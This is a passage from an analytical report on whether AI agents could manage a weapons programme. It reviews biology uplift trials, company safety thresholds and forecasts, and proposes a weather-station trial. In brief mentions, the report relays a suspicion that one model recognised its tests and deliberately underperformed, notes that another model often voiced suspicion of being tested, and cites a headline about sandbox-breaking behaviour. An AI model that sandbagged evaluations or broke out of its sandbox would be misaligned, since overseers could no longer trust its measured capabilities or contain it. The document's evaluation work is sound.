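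A physical programme lacks most of what helped the two ports:

| Condition | In the ports | In a physical programme |
|---|---|---|
| A working original | The old program, complete and exact | At best, written instructions from another site |
| A clear test | Pass or fail, on every change | Often an ambiguous result |
| Quick feedback | Many rounds of testing a day | Days or weeks for each experiment |
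| Cheap repetition | A failed attempt costs computing time | A failed attempt uses up supplies and staff time |
| Undoing mistakes | Restore a saved copy | Often impossible |
| Parallel work | Dozens of agents at once | Limited by staff, space and instruments |

Slow feedback may be the most serious of these. Bun went through 135 rounds of automated testing in about a week. At one round a week, the pace of the dairy's yoghurt experiments, 135 rounds would take more than two and a half years. The dairy could run some experiments at the same time, but Bun's developers needed the results of each round to know what to fix before the next.

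Staff at the Soviet production site in Kazakhstan spent five years transferring a process that already worked elsewhere, a task similar to porting software. Unlike a program, which behaves almost identically on two similar computers, a biological process may not work the same way in a different building.

These differences matter less for a programme's desk work. Reading, planning, calculating and record-keeping are more like writing software, although they rarely come with a million automatic checks.

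### Novices working on biology at a desk

Researchers measure how much AI helps a person as *uplift*, the improvement in the person's results over the same work done without AI. The most thorough published study of desk work in biology is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). "Dual-use" work has both legitimate and harmful applications, and "in silico" means done on a computer.

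The study had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as philosophy and English and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without AI. Everyone could use the internet, and participants working with AI could also consult several models from 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The tasks came from eight sets, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

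AI raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds of a right answer at 5% are 1 to 19, and 4.16 times those odds corresponds to about 18%. Even with AI, the novices were wrong more than four times out of five, though several of the tests were strict and required them to select every correct statement from a list.

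On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores understate what experts could do with more time or with AI.

On one long task, AI gave no measurable benefit. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the most important published paper on the subject. If they are right, much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding the right information, and someone who already had it would gain less. But the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and models sometimes refused to help with it, so the result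 is weak evidence either way.

The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, and a few found questions from two of the tests online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting results early for one of those tests and asked participants not to look at the answers.

### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic has run controlled trials of planning, which is closer than question-answering to directing a programme. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of criteria. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher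 than the control group and made far fewer critical errors.

In its safety report on Opus 4, Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times. The control group averaged 25%, so the Opus 4 group must have averaged about 63%. When Opus 4 came out, the longest horizon METR had measured was about two hours, yet the model substantially improved plans that people had up to two days to write. The measured horizon didn't limit the length of the work the model could help with.

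Epoch AI criticised Anthropic for treating a fivefold improvement as the sign of serious risk without explaining where that figure came from. Five times 25% is 125%, so either the marking scale went above 100% or no group could have reached the threshold. Epoch AI also objected that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated how much relevant skill the participants had.

A ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 40%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of only about 1.6 times. This matters in small trials, where a few strong or weak participants can move the average. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten people.

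Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan is an imperfect substitute for carrying out the work, because it leaves out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant benefit from the models of that time. The difference is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that models have improved, though the two experiments also had different participants. In Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models from about the same period as Opus 4, AI made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the central tasks, so AI that improves plans evidently does not always improve laboratory results.

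### Who can supervise the agents

On the optimistic view, a supervisor needs to add only a little. In the library example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 16% chance of finishing all 25 stages if somebody catches 95% of its failures. Sumner didn't need to write the code or read all of it. Danjou couldn't have written his program, but he knew what it was supposed to do and had tests to show whether it did. Their experience suggests that a supervisor can lack some of the skills a project requires if the checks are good.

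Novices don't seem to provide such checks. On several of the tests in Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one test of molecular biology, the models reached 49% and the novices 25%. Most of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, but they evidently rejected good answers or chose badly between conflicting ones. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. (Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge, was an exception. There the novices scored 28% and the best model alone 21%.)

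The novices were also overconfident. When participants with AI reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time. Someone who is sure a bad result is good has no reason to try again. If a supervisor in the library example caught only half the failures, the chance of finishing would be about 4 in 100,000, even with five attempts at each stage.

Novices who followed the model's advice without question would often have scored higher on these tests. They would also have left the model's mistakes uncorrected, as often happened in Active Site's trial. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so evidence from 2025 may understate what novices can do now.

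Expert supervisors, by contrast, are best able to direct agents but already know much of what the agents could tell them, so they mainly gain labour. Sumner had written the first version of Bun and had done a similar port by hand, so he probably learned little from Claude about how to do the rewrite, but he would never have attempted it without Claude. Labour at a desk may help a weapons programme less, because much of the delay there comes from experiments and from making different teams' work fit together.

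Experts also have limited time. According to daily.dev, code review became the bottleneck in Microsoft's trial once the agent could write code quickly. In software, tests can take over much of that review, but a laboratory with one experienced scientist can't reduce its reliance on that scientist's judgement in the same way.

A horizon figure is most informative about someone who wants to hand over a whole project and wait for the result. Uplift trials are better evidence about a novice who does the work personally and asks for advice, because the advice comes one question at a time.

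Task-horizon measurements are least informative about organisations that already have some skilled staff, money and working facilities, such as a government programme or a well-funded group that lacks a few specialists. Their staff can judge much of what an agent produces and do the physical work themselves, so the length of task that an agent can finish alone hardly limits them. AI might add little to what such an organisation already knows, or it might supply the missing expertise. The uplift trials don't show which is more likely, because their participants were mostly novices. None of the trials tested whether AI helps people combine the work of different teams, which the Soviet and US programmes struggled to do.

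## How safety frameworks use the figures, and what a direct test would look like

AI companies have to choose safeguards for each new model without knowing whether it could help anyone combine the work of several teams. They follow published safety frameworks, which consist mainly of rules that require certain protections if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* traces this idea to the company's first framework, from September 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons, and separate ones for automating AI research. None of the three uses a time horizon to judge whether a model could manage a weapons programme.

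### Long tasks as evidence about AI research

Anthropic's framework once had a benchmark for autonomy that was much like a horizon, "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Agents can now complete longer tasks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead bases the threshold on the speed of research. A model crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

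The same threshold also covers energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic tests only AI research, because current models are probably good at it and other fields are harder to assess. Anthropic therefore has no test of whether AI could do the work of a top weapons-research team, which would meet the threshold.

Project length still matters in judging AI research. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives METR's reasons, which don't include a time-horizon measurement. METR relied mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. It also ran three tests of its own, and the model fell short of experts on the two that required the most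 judgement. METR suspects that much real research provides sparser and more expensive feedback than tests do, which would be even truer of laboratory work.

Two months later, Anthropic told METR that Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could automate all of Anthropic's AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic stated in a financial filing the day after the release that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expects from future models.

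OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, but not its sister model Sol. According to Mowshowitz, the tests behind that rating include finding out why experiments failed, speeding up calculations on a chip and training small models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can replace, at a similar cost, any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. Neither level specifies a task length.

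### What decides the biological and chemical ratings

The next table summarises the biological and chemical levels. OpenAI's "High" follows the definition in its *ChatGPT agent* safety report, and "Critical" follows its 2025 framework.

| Level | Who gets help | With what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice | Creating severe biological harm |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or no human part at all |
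| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | New weapons |
| Google, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Additional harm on a severe scale |

Nearly all of these levels concern help that a model gives to people. The exception is half of OpenAI's Critical level, which comes closest to describing an AI-run programme. A model would reach this level if, once connected to equipment, it could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

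The evidence behind GPT-6.2's High rating for biology and chemistry was mixed. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests for that level. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought Astra was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. To prepare for models that reach Critical, OpenAI is now developing four scenarios to analyse in detail.

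OpenAI can rate a model High as a precaution, as it did with ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had specialists work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. On a computer-scored virology test with images, the model got 58%, compared with 22% for experts.

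The test most like a project was a 16-hour exercise with a defensive aim. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists. When different teams tried new scenarios with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, the teams did 120 hours of work in 16 hours. The 120-hour figure resembles a task horizon, but it describes written plans that people and AI produced together, and no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

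Anthropic did consider management to some extent in its decision on CB-2. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made plans that ignored limits on laboratory space and staff, and that it "misses how errors compound across a multi-step program". A programme manager would need to do better at both, but the evidence is experts' impressions of plans that no team carried out. Anthropic also suspects that these weaknesses were worse in the version it tested, which had its safeguards removed.

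Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have changed its mind. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, recommends new CB-2 tests, larger trials with people and independent risk assessments.

Even short biological tasks can expose the problems AI agents have with working alone. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models could choose and operate specialised biology software. Most of the agents couldn't operate it consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes in working autonomously. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, so a lack of biological knowledge was probably not the main obstacle.

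### From horizon growth to biological risk

Outside the companies, a 2025 forecast used horizons to estimate when AI could increase biological risk. It started from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and a doubling time of four months. On that trend, agents would complete half of eight-hour tasks by about April 2026 and 80% by about December. The forecast assumed that such an agent could significantly help experts develop new biological weapons, and so placed that danger in late 2026.

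The connection depends entirely on that assumption. Nobody has measured how much an AI with an eight-hour horizon on software tasks would help with biological research, and the forecast itself described horizons as very weak proxies at best.

Task horizons grew roughly as forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at 50% success in February 2026, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours by May, one doubling short of eight. Yet in November neither OpenAI nor Anthropic judged that its new models had reached the level for expert help with new weapons. The forecast could still be right, because the companies could be wrong. As early as June, Anthropic described its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

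The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts about biological tests directly, so their answers didn't depend on converting software hours into biological skill. Their median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. But a troubleshooting test doesn't measure whether AI can keep a programme running.

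### A twelve-week trial

A direct test could use a harmless project organised like a weapons programme, such as building weather stations, that needs several kinds of expertise, stages that depend on earlier ones, outside suppliers and slow feedback. Each team would have 12 weeks to design, build and install ten stations, which would have to give accurate readings for the last three of those weeks. The team would also write instructions for strangers to use to build an eleventh station, because the Soviet programme took years to move a process to a new site.

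Suppose each team has three people working 20 hours a week, for a total of 720 hours. The organisers randomly assign 60 teams to three equal groups:

- people in charge, with the internet but no AI;
- people in charge, with the internet and AI agents;
- an AI agent in charge, with people doing the physical work and anything else it asks of them.

Comparing the two groups led by people shows how much AI helps. The group led by an agent tests premise 3 of the alarming argument, that AI can run the project.

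All the teams have the same budget and buy from real suppliers. The organisers arrange for a supplier to cancel every team's order in week four, and some of the sensors begin to drift in week seven. Experts judge 12 milestones, such as a working prototype and a station that survives heavy rain, without knowing which group each team belongs to.

The number of teams determines how small an effect the trial can detect. If a share p1 of teams finish without AI and p2 finish with it, a standard approximation for the number needed is

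teams per group = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Suppose a quarter of teams finish without AI, and the number of milestones a team passes has a standard deviation of three:

| Teams per group | Finishing rate with AI that the trial could detect | Difference in milestones that it could detect |
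|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 3.8 of 12 |
| 20 | 65% | 2.7 of 12 |
| 55 | 50% | 1.6 of 12 |

With 20 teams per group, AI would have to raise the finishing rate from 25% to about 65% for the trial to detect the effect reliably, so it could easily miss a useful but moderate effect. If the project were so hard that only 5% of teams finished without AI, the rate with AI would have to reach nearly 40%. A pilot would help the organisers avoid choosing a project that hard, and tracking milestones would still provide information if hardly any teams finished.

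For each error, an observer records when it arose, who caught it (the agent, a team member, a supplier or a judge) and whether the repair worked. Because nobody can count errors that everyone missed, the organisers also plant some, such as a mislabelled part or an invoice for twice the agreed amount. If the 20 teams led by AI produced 200 known errors and caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, allowing for similarities between errors in the same team. That would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 95%, a difference that mattered greatly in the library example.

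A real project, with genuine invoices and late deliveries, would also contain fewer signs of a test than a simulation, although the planted errors might still reveal the trial. This matters because Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models' output expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of any other recent Claude model.

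### Cost, delay and transfer

The trial needs 180 people for a total of 43,200 hours, nearly twice the hours scheduled for Active Site's laboratory trial. At $40 an hour, wages come to about $1.7 million, before parts, judges and computing. The trial would be expensive, but not out of proportion to what researchers have already done.

Delay may be a bigger problem. If recruitment, the trial and the analysis take nine months, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest horizon will have grown nearly sixfold by the time the results come out. A success would still be useful to know about, because newer agents could probably run the project too, but a failure would apply only to an old model. The trial is therefore better at showing what AI can do than what it can't, unless the agents fail so badly that a few months of progress seem unlikely to matter.

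Later trials could be cheaper if researchers reused the results from the teams without AI, since people's ability to build weather stations won't change much in a year. The comparison wouldn't be valid if the later trials recruited a different kind of participant.

An agent that managed the weather stations well could still fail at a weapons programme, because the trial leaves out secrecy, living material and suppliers who might report a customer. Failure in the trial might not rule out success in a weapons programme either, because volunteers have less reason to rescue a badly managed project than committed members of an organisation do.

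### Cheaper substitutes

Most of the abilities in the trial can be tested separately in hours or days:

| Test | Missing ability that it covers | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a half-finished project | Understanding other people's work and finding its faults | Living with the agent's own earlier decisions |
| Revise a plan after a setback | Changing the plan | Noticing that the plan has failed |
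| Find contradictions planted in project records | Noticing failure | Acting on it when that costs time and money |
| Improve on earlier, graded attempts | Learning from results | Waiting and paying for each new result |
| Plan as a team for 16 hours | Combining different people's expertise | Suppliers and physical work |

Anthropic's CoBench test is already a version of the half-finished project. A model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The same method would work for the weather stations once one team had finished. An agent could start from that team's records as they stood at week six, and judges would already know what went wrong after that.

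Anthropic has also tested whether models can learn from earlier attempts. It gave models eight graded reports by an older model on a biological design problem and told them to do better. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than it had without the reports, whereas earlier models had improved on all but one. However, the models also had 24 hours of computing time instead of two, so the reports may not explain the whole improvement.

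Scoring a revised plan would be the easiest of these tests to set up. The agent gets the weather project's schedule, budget and emails up to week four, and experts judge how it responds to the supplier's cancellation. The test measures only replanning if the organisers announce the cancellation, but if they mention it only in the hundredth email, the agent also has to notice that its plan no longer works. The difference between its scores in the two versions would show how much of the difficulty lies in noticing.

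A company could put every new model through all the tests that need only an agent. But an agent might do well on them all and still fail over 12 weeks, for example by forgetting in week nine why it changed suppliers in week four. The company would need to run a full trial of the same model to find out whether the short tests predict success on a long project.
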